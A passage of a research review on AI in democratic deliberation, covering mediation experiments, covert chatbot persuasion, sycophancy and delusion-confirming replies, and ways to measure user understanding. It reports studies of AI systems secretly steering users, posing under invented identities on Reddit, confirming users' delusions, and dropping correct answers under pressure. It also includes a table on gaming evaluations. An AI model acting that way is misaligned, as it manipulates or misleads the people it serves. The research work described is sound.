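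Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. Members may endorse it as an honest record of a "settled disagreement". Such a record seems worthwhile, and it would not interfere with anyone's judgement. But Tessler and colleagues also count convergence as a success in their experiments, and convergence is welcome only if people had good reasons to change their views.

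Palomo Hernández, in the same summary, argues that technical choices reflect views about what deliberation is for. The rule for combining rankings is an example. Suppose three members of a group of five most want to lower the voting age, then to try the lower age in local elections, then to keep the current age. The other two have the opposite order. Lowering the age beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, one of the ranked-choice rules suitable for the machine. A rule that considers only the unhappiest member would choose the local trial, because it is nobody's last choice.

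Neither rule is neutral, and group members would probably not notice which one the designers had picked. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues present the rule as an advantage, because designers can state it openly and change it to protect minorities. They also report that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. A mediator with a disclosed rule is much easier to challenge than an ordinary chatbot that produces a summary by an unstated method.

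Another criticism is that the members never talk to each other. A post on the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* page argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that private mediation loses nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships.

### Helping people talk to each other

An AI can also stay out of a discussion and only suggest how people word their messages. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one partner three rewordings of some messages before they were sent. One restated the other side's point, one acknowledged it as legitimate, and one was more polite. These participants could send,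 edit or ignore the suggestions, and they accepted about two-thirds of them.

When the model had offered one partner at least one rewording, the other partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. Both partners became more willing to let political opponents express their views, an effect that reached about 6 points for the other partner in full-length chats. Views on gun policy changed no more than in chats without the AI. The benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again nearly three months later.

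People's views on gun policy didn't shift more with the tool than without it, which is good evidence that the tool wasn't steering them on the issue. Its effect on what they said is less clear. An automated analysis found that the rewordings kept to the same topics, but they also contained more hedges. For example, "Background checks might help" is about the same topic as "Background checks work" but makes a weaker claim. A writer who accepts the softer version may give the other person a wrong idea of how strongly the writer feels.

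In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI before the group discussion instead of during it. The 1,173 American participants, in 391 groups of three, read a neutral primer on facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid or funding for public broadcasting. Some then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that supplied no arguments but helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video.

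About 62% of the groups that used the chatbot had a better discussion than the typical group that watched the video, judged by how well people justified their views and how respectfully they treated other views. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason poorly without someone to challenge them. The chatbot's benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed. One weakness is that the same language model ran the chatbot and graded the discussions, though the researchers checked its grades against another model's and against human ratings.

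By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a 7-point scale, and in the same direction on average. The only difference was that people who used the chatbot did more of their rethinking before the discussion began. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone. This result is better evidence than a match with an old poll, because random assignment let the researchers compare chatbot users with similar people discussing the same policies at the same time.

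The clearest case of an AI helping people share evidence comes from a task with a right answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts the others lacked, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so members could identify the best one only by pooling their facts. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned hasty agreement. It had no information about the candidates beyond what members wrote in the chat.

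The number of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 15 of 46 (33%) without the AI to 26 of 46 (57%) with it, whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged members privately. When it addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the same person, so part of the improvement may have come simply from members agreeing more often. Because the AI had no answer of its own to promote, there is much less reason to worry that it steered members towards a favourite, but the method also can't help when no member has the missing fact.

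Real consultations already use AI, mostly for routine tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a review of 50 cases in 22 countries, in which the most common uses were analysing large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating.

A more ambitious idea is to have an AI agent deliberate in each person's place. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a trial of this with 746 people. Participants preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. An agent also had more influence on the final policy when its instructions made it wordier or less cooperative. In a consultation run this way, people who knew how to write such instructions would have more say than others.

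## How assistants influence people in ordinary use

In most conversations with an assistant, users choose the topic. They ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, and politics comes up only occasionally. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 American conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, over one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations.

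Politics and elections made up a growing share of conversations as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A slanted assistant could probably do the most harm in these contests, because voters tend to have weaker opinions about them and fewer other sources of information.

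### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how a slanted assistant influences users who choose the topics themselves. They built a chatbot platform with web search and voice features like those of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, 3,160 people entered the experiment. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

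For 1,422 of the participants, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot had to do this when a conversation offered a natural opening, and otherwise leave the subject alone. It could argue at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these people to have one conversation at the end of the eight weeks with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

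Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. When the researchers treated one of their questions as an imaginary ballot, the open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign changed it by one point, which could easily have been chance.

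To make the covert chatbot's task easier, Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a topic on which few Americans have firm views and which can come up naturally in talk about jobs, money or AI. Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people in the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Overall, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

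### How much of the gap comes from rarity

The covert instruction increased the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the effect on them was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of 0.36. People whom the argument never reached therefore account for a factor of two in a gap of more than ten. Something else has to explain the remaining factor of about five.

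Timing may explain part of this. Participants answered the final questions straight after the open conversation, but they might have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. That figure is only suggestive, because these people differed from the rest in what they chose to talk about.

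The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in an open one. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their views moved no further.

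A smaller test during the first four weeks suggests that a hidden slant matters more when the user is already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which was told to be either favourable or balanced on the topic. Participants who got the favourable version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than those who got the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Unlike in most persuasion experiments, both groups discussed the issue, so the difference comes from the slant. People who ask an assistant to explain a ballot measure are in much the same position as these participants.

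People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points out of five, and were a little less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, but it looks like a weak one, since the same people trusted and used the chatbot about as much as everyone else.

The experiment tested one policy and a deliberately restrained instruction, and participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. The researchers also cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted. When AI competed with champion debaters, most of its effect disappeared within ten months, and a later measurement in this experiment might have found a smaller gap. The covert chatbot also worked by adding arguments, whereas an assistant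 that answered questions about basic income but left out inconvenient studies would give users much less to notice.

### Whether persuasion is missing from the world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay posted on LessWrong in November, argues that the large persuasive effects found in laboratories have not appeared outside them. Campaigns in the midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those chatted for an hour or more, or two or three of every thousand voters texted.

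The canvassing figures are better evidence than the adverts. An AI-generated advert can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. The text messages offered the kind of conversation that works in experiments, but almost nobody wanted one.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He thinks that building a persuasive system is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but far from enough to transform politics.

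Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle for an assistant they already consult every day. The difficulty is bringing them to the right subject, as Velez and colleagues found.

The strongest reply to Tadepalli is that slow influence would look the same as no influence. Tadepalli looks for a late swing that polls partly missed. If assistants had instead shifted voters slightly every month for two years, the polls would already have included the change, and the result would not have been surprising. If most people used assistants with the same slant, there would also be no unaffected group to compare them with.

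If the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 standard deviations recurred every eight weeks without fading, the total after a year would be about 0.22, more than half the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up in their weekly surveys, but each weekly estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04, so they could easily have missed such slow growth.

This reply is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that slow influence exists. Anyone who believes in it should be able to say what would reveal it. Researchers could randomly assign people to differently slanted assistants for a year or more. Velez and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, in which outside auditors repeatedly send chatbots the same questions and watch for answers that become more political.

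Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, also gives more weight to the weak signs from the real world than to the experiments. Linch's best guess puts AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional, though the essay stresses how hard it is to measure. But the essay also includes evidence against the sceptics. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. The accounts had no trouble getting attention, because people on the forum had asked for arguments. But some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, using invented life stories that nobody had asked for and that an honest assistant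 could not have used.

### Conversations that confirm a distorted belief

The worst effects may lie outside politics. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of what they call disempowerment, meaning that a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values.

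The researchers could not read so many private conversations by hand, so they used models. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of risk. For risks to users' beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, while confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information counted as severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, though that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

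Claude posed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that posed this severe risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

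False beliefs usually began as a user's own suspicion, which Claude then agreed with. Claude rarely invented them. In one group of conversations, users said they were being followed or watched, Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users treated each confirmation as further proof. Some of the people who adopted distorted beliefs ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended.

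Records like these can show how often something happens and in what setting, but not what a user would otherwise have believed. Someone who is sure that the neighbours are spying might have become just as sure without Claude, or might have dropped the idea after talking to a sceptical friend. Sharma and colleagues consider their count of adopted beliefs a likely lower bound, because many people never return to tell Claude what they did next. But the count could also overstate how many beliefs Claude caused.

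The researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when people had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users apparently mark Claude down for harm they can see, but they don't notice when a belief they hold is false. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them.

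### What models do when a user objects

An assistant can also give up a correct answer under pressure, and such pressure occurs in practice. Huang found that users in real ChatGPT conversations object to about a fifth of the replies that challenge their position. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by asking each one 210 questions and then sending scripted objections, which produced 32,340 replies.

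The researchers wrote six types of objection, in which a user disputed the fact, the evidence for it, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, its right to give advice, or the safety of that advice. The scripted objections, such as "That's completely false", gave the model no new evidence. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that gave in to an objection on those questions was nearly always making a mistake.

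Earlier tests usually recorded only whether a model kept its answer. Alnasser and colleagues also recorded whose authority the reply relied on, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered. Models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Yet 85% of replies validated the user in some way. A third contained an apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its claim. One model, told that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall was wrong, agreed, apologised and gave the same date again. A user can't tell from such a reply whether the assistant has accepted the correction.

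The models differed widely in how often they dropped a claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model in 40%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since an equally small Qwen model dropped its claim in only 1.8%. Among the newer commercial models, Grok 4.1 kept its claims at least 25 percentage points more often than average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept them at least 24 points less often and often deferred to the user.

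A model that never concedes is not necessarily a good one, because under the closing rule of a critical discussion, an arguer whose defence fails should withdraw the claim. These objections contained nothing that could defeat a sound claim, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 would concede to a good reason. Deferring to an outside authority can also be sensible. After an objection to health advice, 57% of replies referred the user to one, often a doctor.

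The comparisons between models are approximate. Another model labelled the replies, and two people who labelled a sample agreed on what had happened to the claim only 69% of the time. They agreed more often on the simpler question of whether the model had kept or dropped the claim.

### Accuracy under pressure and users' approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, told two sycophantic versions to put agreement first to different degrees, and gave the ordinary version no special instructions. The general knowledge questions and the questions with pushback came from different tests, so figures in the table can be compared only within a column.

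| Version | Correct on general knowledge, no pressure | Correct after repeated pushback | Discussions in which the user lost confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 14% |
| Ordinary | 54% | 60% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 10% |

All four versions of the model had about the same knowledge, but the instructions changed how well the model stuck to correct answers when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong one.

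Naveed and Fain then had 200 people use one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, including whether a four-day week should become standard. People rated the objective version 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. They also trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (3.7 compared with 4.3). Neither sycophantic version scored clearly higher than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. It matched the user's stated view 72% of the time on a test where 50% would be neutral.

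People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, whichever version they used. They moved towards a more extreme position in 19% of discussions with the objective version and 28% with the ordinary one, though Naveed and Fain did not report a test of that difference. On a contested question such as the four-day week, a loss of confidence may be a sensible response to good objections, or it may mean that the assistant was discouraging. Naveed and Fain did not check whether participants could explain the arguments they had heard.

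In a second study, 198 people asked an assistant for feedback on two emails they had written. Those who used the objective version added more words than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were not measurably better. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, so there may have been little to improve.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and how often it agreed. If people disliked the tone, a developer could make the assistant warmer without making it less accurate. If they disliked the disagreement itself, any assistant that corrects its users will lose some approval, however politely it does so. An experiment could separate the two by varying whether the assistant disagrees while keeping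 its tone the same.

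## Ways to measure understanding and respect for the user's judgement

To find out whether a conversation helped users understand something, researchers have to decide what a person who understands it can do, then ask users to do it.

### From a definition to a test

Suppose an assistant tells a user that penicillin won't cure a cold because viruses cause colds. The user can believe this without understanding why penicillin doesn't work on viruses. The assistant hasn't explained that penicillin works by damaging bacterial cell walls, which viruses don't have.

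The philosopher Alison Hills would say that this user lacks "cognitive control". *Understanding* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains the term. On Hills's account, people who understand why something is true grasp how the reasons and the conclusion are connected. They can explain the connection in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same when the details change. Evaluators could test each ability by asking users a question after a conversation.

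| Ability | Question | Answer that shows understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining in one's own words | A friend wants penicillin for a cold. What would you say? | It connects how penicillin works with what viruses lack |
| Drawing the conclusion from the reasons | Penicillin damages cell walls, and viruses have none. What follows for a cold? | Penicillin won't cure it |
| Handling a changed case | Some bacteria have no cell wall. Would penicillin kill them? | No |

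The changed case is the most revealing test, because a user who has only memorised "antibiotics kill bacteria" will wrongly answer yes. Explanations are harder to mark, because someone with a good memory can repeat the assistant's sentences. Waiting a few days helps, as does asking for an explanation that a child could follow. Asking the user to draw a conclusion is a weak test if they have already heard it, so the tester should choose one that never came up.

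Asking people whether they understood doesn't reliably measure their understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by the psychologist Frank Keil, according to whom people often think they know how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Poor explanations can also produce a strong sense of understanding, as conspiracy theories do.

Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that knowledge takes ability too, since someone who knows that a traffic light is red would have noticed if it had been green. That point matters little to a tester, who needs to know which users can answer the changed case, whatever the difference is called. Paulina Sliwa's objection in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* matters more in practice. Sliwa argues that Hills's abilities are too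 narrow an account of moral understanding, partly because they leave out first-hand experience. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home might pass all three tests and still understand the choice less well than a person who has made it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another. Hills thinks this is difficult or impossible, because people can't usually acquire an ability just by being told something. Stephen Grimm's counterexample is a person who explains being late with the word "traffic". One word is enough because the listener already knows about roads and rush hours. An assistant's explanation can likewise work for one user and fail for another, depending on what each already knows, so a tester can't judge from the text alone whether it will work.

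### Stating the other side's case

People disagree about whether a city should limit rents, but they can still understand the debate well or badly. One test is to ask a supporter of rent control to write the case against it, then ask opponents whether they recognise the argument as their own.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a strict version of this on the economics site Econlib (2011). Caplan called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Multicore, in *Ideological Turing Tests*, quotes the procedure. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Readers who guessed at random would pick Caplan one time in six, so a much higher share would mean that Caplan had failed. People have tried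 the idea informally. Leah Libresco ran a version between Christians and atheists in 2011, according to *Can You Pass an Ideological Turing Test?*

In an ideological Turing test, people try to pass as holders of a view they reject. Caplan considers passing a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom. That seems too strong, because a good mimic could pass by picking up the other side's vocabulary. An astronomer might also fail to pass as a flat-Earther because they have never had a reason to learn the several flat-Earth theories. The test is better suited to contested questions, with judges who look at the reasons and ignore the style.

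To test whether an assistant helps people understand a debate, researchers could have half of a group discuss rent control with it and the other half discuss something else. Everyone would then write the case for the side of the rent control debate they reject. If people who hold that side accept more of the cases written by the first group, the assistant has improved that group's understanding of the debate, even if nobody changed their mind.

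### How KnowSim tracks what a user knows

Tests on people are slow and expensive. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with a simulated user whose knowledge changes during the conversation.

A language model first breaks a reference answer into concepts, usually 10 to 30, and links them in a graph. An arrow from one concept to another means that people need the earlier one to understand the later one. A tiny graph for the penicillin question could have three concepts:

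- Walls: penicillin damages the cell walls of bacteria.
- Viruses: viruses cause colds and have no cell walls.
- Colds: penicillin doesn't cure a cold.

Arrows run from Walls and Viruses to Colds. At any moment, the simulated user is in one of four states for each concept. Concepts the user knows less well take more effort to process, and KnowSim represents this effort as a load.

| State | Points | Load when someone mentions the concept | Extra load when the user reasons about it |
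|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Struggling | 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Partial understanding | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Knows well | 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A simulated novice starts out unaware of half the concepts and knows a tenth of them well. An advanced user knows 80% of them well. One language model writes the user's messages, which must fit these states, and labels how well the assistant explained each concept. Fixed rules then update the states after every exchange:

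1. A good explanation moves a concept up one state.
2. A brief or inaccurate mention moves it up only from unaware to struggling.
3. Prerequisites set a ceiling. A user can know a concept well only if they already know all its prerequisites well. If the weakest prerequisite is at partial understanding, the concept can rise no further than that, and if the weakest is lower still, it stops at struggling.
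4. Too much material at once slows progress.
5. No concept ever moves down.

For the fourth rule, KnowSim adds up the loads in the exchange, plus 0.35 for each concept the user merely restates. It compares the total with a capacity of 0.55 times the number of concepts, rounded to a whole number and never less than 2. When the load is above capacity, a good explanation achieves only part of a step:

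share of a step = 1 / (1 + ((load − capacity) / capacity)²)

The user keeps this partial progress, and later explanations add to it.

KnowSim calculates three scores from the changes in state. Knowledge Gain is the total number of points the user gains across all concepts. Cognitive Overload is the average of load divided by capacity, counting any exchange above capacity as 1. Delivery Calibration measures whether the assistant explained the right things at the right time:

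Delivery Calibration = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the number of concepts the user took in divided by the number the assistant explained, and R is the number the user took in divided by the number of teachable concepts. A concept is teachable if the user doesn't yet know it well and has the background to understand it at least partially. All the counts cover the whole conversation, so a concept can count more than once.

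### Two assistants and three concepts

Suppose a user partly understands Walls, is struggling with Viruses and is unaware of Colds. The capacity is 2. The user asks for help without attempting any reasoning.

A patient assistant explains only Walls and Viruses in its first message. The load is 0.70 + 1.00 = 1.70, which is below capacity, so both concepts move up a state. In its second message, it explains Viruses again, and the user now knows both concepts well.

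A hurried assistant explains all three concepts in its first message. The load is 0.70 + 1.00 + 1.75 = 3.45, so each explanation completes only 0.66 of a step. If a concept moves up only once its fractions add up to a whole step, no concept moves up yet. When the assistant explains all three again, each concept's total reaches 1.31 and it moves up one state.

| After two messages | Patient assistant | Hurried assistant |
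|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Gain | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Cognitive Overload | (0.85 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.60 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.00 |
| Delivery Calibration | P = 3/3, R = 3/4, score 0.86 | P = 2/6, R = 2/4, score 0.40 |

Knowledge Gain alone can't distinguish the patient assistant from the hurried one, though only the patient assistant's user is ready to understand why penicillin fails against colds. The hurried assistant gets no Delivery Calibration credit for moving Colds up, because its user didn't yet have the background for it.

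Lee and colleagues used KnowSim to compare nine language models. DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most but overloaded them more than almost any other model did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall with advanced users. With novices, 65% of the concepts the models explained were wasted because the user lacked the background or was overloaded. With advanced users, the models' usual fault was explaining what the users already knew.

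### How well KnowSim matches people

Lee and colleagues checked the KnowSim simulator against 705 sessions in which people discussed competition mathematics or specialist questions with an assistant. They varied either the model or its teaching style. Within each level of knowledge, they took pairs of assistants that had produced noticeably different results with people and tested whether KnowSim ranked the same one higher. It did in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 for specialist questions (74%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

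KnowSim agreed with people most often for novices, in 13 of 13 mathematics comparisons, but did no better than chance for people with intermediate knowledge of mathematics. Overall quality was the only score that simpler simulators could also produce. On that score, KnowSim agreed with people 77% of the time and the best simpler simulator 73%, a difference of one comparison in 22.

Most of the human results were also ratings, since only the mathematics sessions included a knowledge test before and after. In those sessions, people tended to learn slightly less from conversations they rated higher in quality (a correlation of −0.27). A simulator's agreement with people's ratings is therefore weak evidence that it can predict learning. KnowSim agreed with the tested gains in 75% of comparisons, but there were far fewer of these than comparisons with ratings.

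A more serious problem is that KnowSim can't measure the harm done by a misleading explanation. Suppose the assistant says that penicillin fails against colds because viruses have extra-thick cell walls. The labelling model has the reference answer, so it should label this an inaccurate mention. But if the user was unaware of Viruses, the mention still moves that concept up to struggling and adds a point to Knowledge Gain. No state represents a user who is confident and wrong. And because concepts never move down, an assistant could persuade the user to abandon a true belief without losing points.

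Asking the misled user about a changed case would reveal the false belief. If asked whether a drug that broke thicker walls would cure a cold, the user would say yes. A better simulator would need a state for false beliefs, scored lower than being unaware, and a rule that allowed knowledge to decrease. It would still miss selective disclosure if the reference answer left out the same evidence as the assistant. Lee and colleagues warn against using KnowSim in place of human studies, though they suggest trying it as a training signal.

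### Proposals for judging the assistant's conduct

Other proposals measure what the assistant does rather than what the user learns. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public tests of "epistemic virtue", with league tables that journalists could use. In a flip test, the tester changes the company or ideology attached to a position and nothing else. The assistant is biased if it judges a policy more favorably when its own maker supports it. To test for sycophancy, the tester changes the user's apparent opinion instead.

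Forethought would also test calibration with proper scoring rules. One such rule takes the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. If an assistant is right about 70% of claims of some kind, saying "70%" every time gives an average of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

while saying "95%" gives about 0.27. Bluffing costs the assistant points, and so does false modesty. The same rule could score the user's forecasts, which would make it possible to reward an assistant for improving them.

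In another proposed test, called pedantic mode, a program lists every claim a careful reader could attribute to the assistant and checks each one against sources. A one-sided answer containing only true statements would pass, so catching it would require Forethought's separate test of thoroughness, which checks that summaries are balanced and searches are broad.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft rules for giving advice. The assistant may raise a consideration the user didn't ask about, but should say openly that it is doing so. When it disagrees, it should state its view, give its reason and move on. In one example, an aide to a US senator asks which health bills to prioritise, and wants ones that can pass and will be popular. In the ideal reply, the assistant recommends bills that meet those criteria. It then separately points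 out that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously, admits that the bill isn't a political winner, and returns to the question.

These rules address George Tsai's worry about paternalism better than a ban on persuasion does, because the user can see what the assistant has added and ignore it. Raters could check replies against them fairly easily. It is harder to apply the draft's rule of thumb for challenging how a user frames a decision, which is to ask whether the user would thank the assistant "either now or in hindsight." Immediate thanks show only that the user approves, and people often approve of flattery. The author spent a couple of days on the draft, calls its conclusions very tentative, and admits that the advice could come across as preachy.

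### Whether users can check a claim and contest it

A polite assistant can still leave users unable to tell whether it is right. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) sets out conditions under which people have good grounds to rely on an answer. One is epistemic access, which means that users can tell whether the evidence supports the particular claim, see why the system chose those sources, and challenge or correct the answer when something is wrong.

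Citations alone don't provide this access. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an evaluation of three legal research tools, which hallucinated in response to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited real cases that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can reject an invented case once they find that it doesn't exist, but a misused real case takes much longer to detect, because they have to read it, find the relevant passage and work out whether that passage is part of the ruling. To measure access, researchers could therefore give lawyers an answer and a realistic amount of time to check it, then count how many find the faults and get them corrected.

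The framework also requires the system to make its limits clear and to treat users as people whose knowledge and needs count. Doing well on one requirement can't make up for failing another. For example, a tool that scores 9 out of 10 on these two requirements and 2 on access averages 6.7, but its users still can't check anything.

Taking users seriously is the closest of these conditions to epistemic respect, and a tester can check for it by varying who appears to be asking the same question. Karnatak and colleagues cite a medical benchmark in which researchers presented the same 22 cases as questions from a patient or from a doctor. Five models gave the doctor more complete guidance. In one example, a model gave a psychiatrist detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose but told a patient with the same problem to see a professional. Automatic grading may miss this fault. In the full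 benchmark, a language model found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful.

Karnatak and colleagues present their framework as a set of principles, not a validated measure. Testers would still have to decide how much access is enough for a given job.

### Three simple checks

A tester can ask an assistant for the best case for rent control and, in a fresh conversation, for the best case against it. People who hold each view then judge the case for their own side. If opponents of rent control are much less satisfied than supporters, the assistant favors one side in a way that a single conversation might not reveal. The voice model that gave its opponents much fuller answers on one side of an argument about feminism than on the other would probably fail this test. The test only suits contested questions, because a good assistant should have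 less to say in favor of a flat Earth than a round one. For factual questions, a better test is whether an outsider who knows only the assistant's aim can predict how users' beliefs will change.

Another check detects selective disclosure. The tester finds out which side the assistant favours, gives it eight studies that support that side and four that oppose it, and asks what the research shows. Because the tester knows all twelve studies, they can count what the assistant leaves out. If it mentions seven of the supporting studies and one of the opposing ones, it has omitted 12.5% of the evidence for its side and 75% of the evidence against it.

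For the last check, researchers return to users after a month and show them their old and new opinions, what the assistant said and what it left out. They then ask whether users are glad to have changed their minds for those reasons. This can catch flattery, pressure and hidden agendas, which people may reject once they see them. Showing what was left out is essential, because people who are still deceived will endorse the change. The follow-ups in the persuasion experiments recorded whether a change lasted, but that can't replace this check because false beliefs can also last for years.

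### What each measure needs and how to game it

| Measure | Known truth | People | Time | How a developer could game it | Tried on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining, concluding and handling changed cases | Yes | Yes | Minutes, or days for a delayed test | Coach users on the likely questions | In part, through tests before and after conversations |
| Stating the opposing case | No | Yes, including holders of that view | About an hour | Teach users the other side's stock phrases | Informally, without an assistant |
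| KnowSim | A reference answer | Only to validate it | Minutes | Name many concepts without teaching them | Yes, its rankings were compared with people's results |
| Forethought's tests of epistemic virtue | For some tests | Few or none | Minutes | Train the model to recognise the tests | Proposed |
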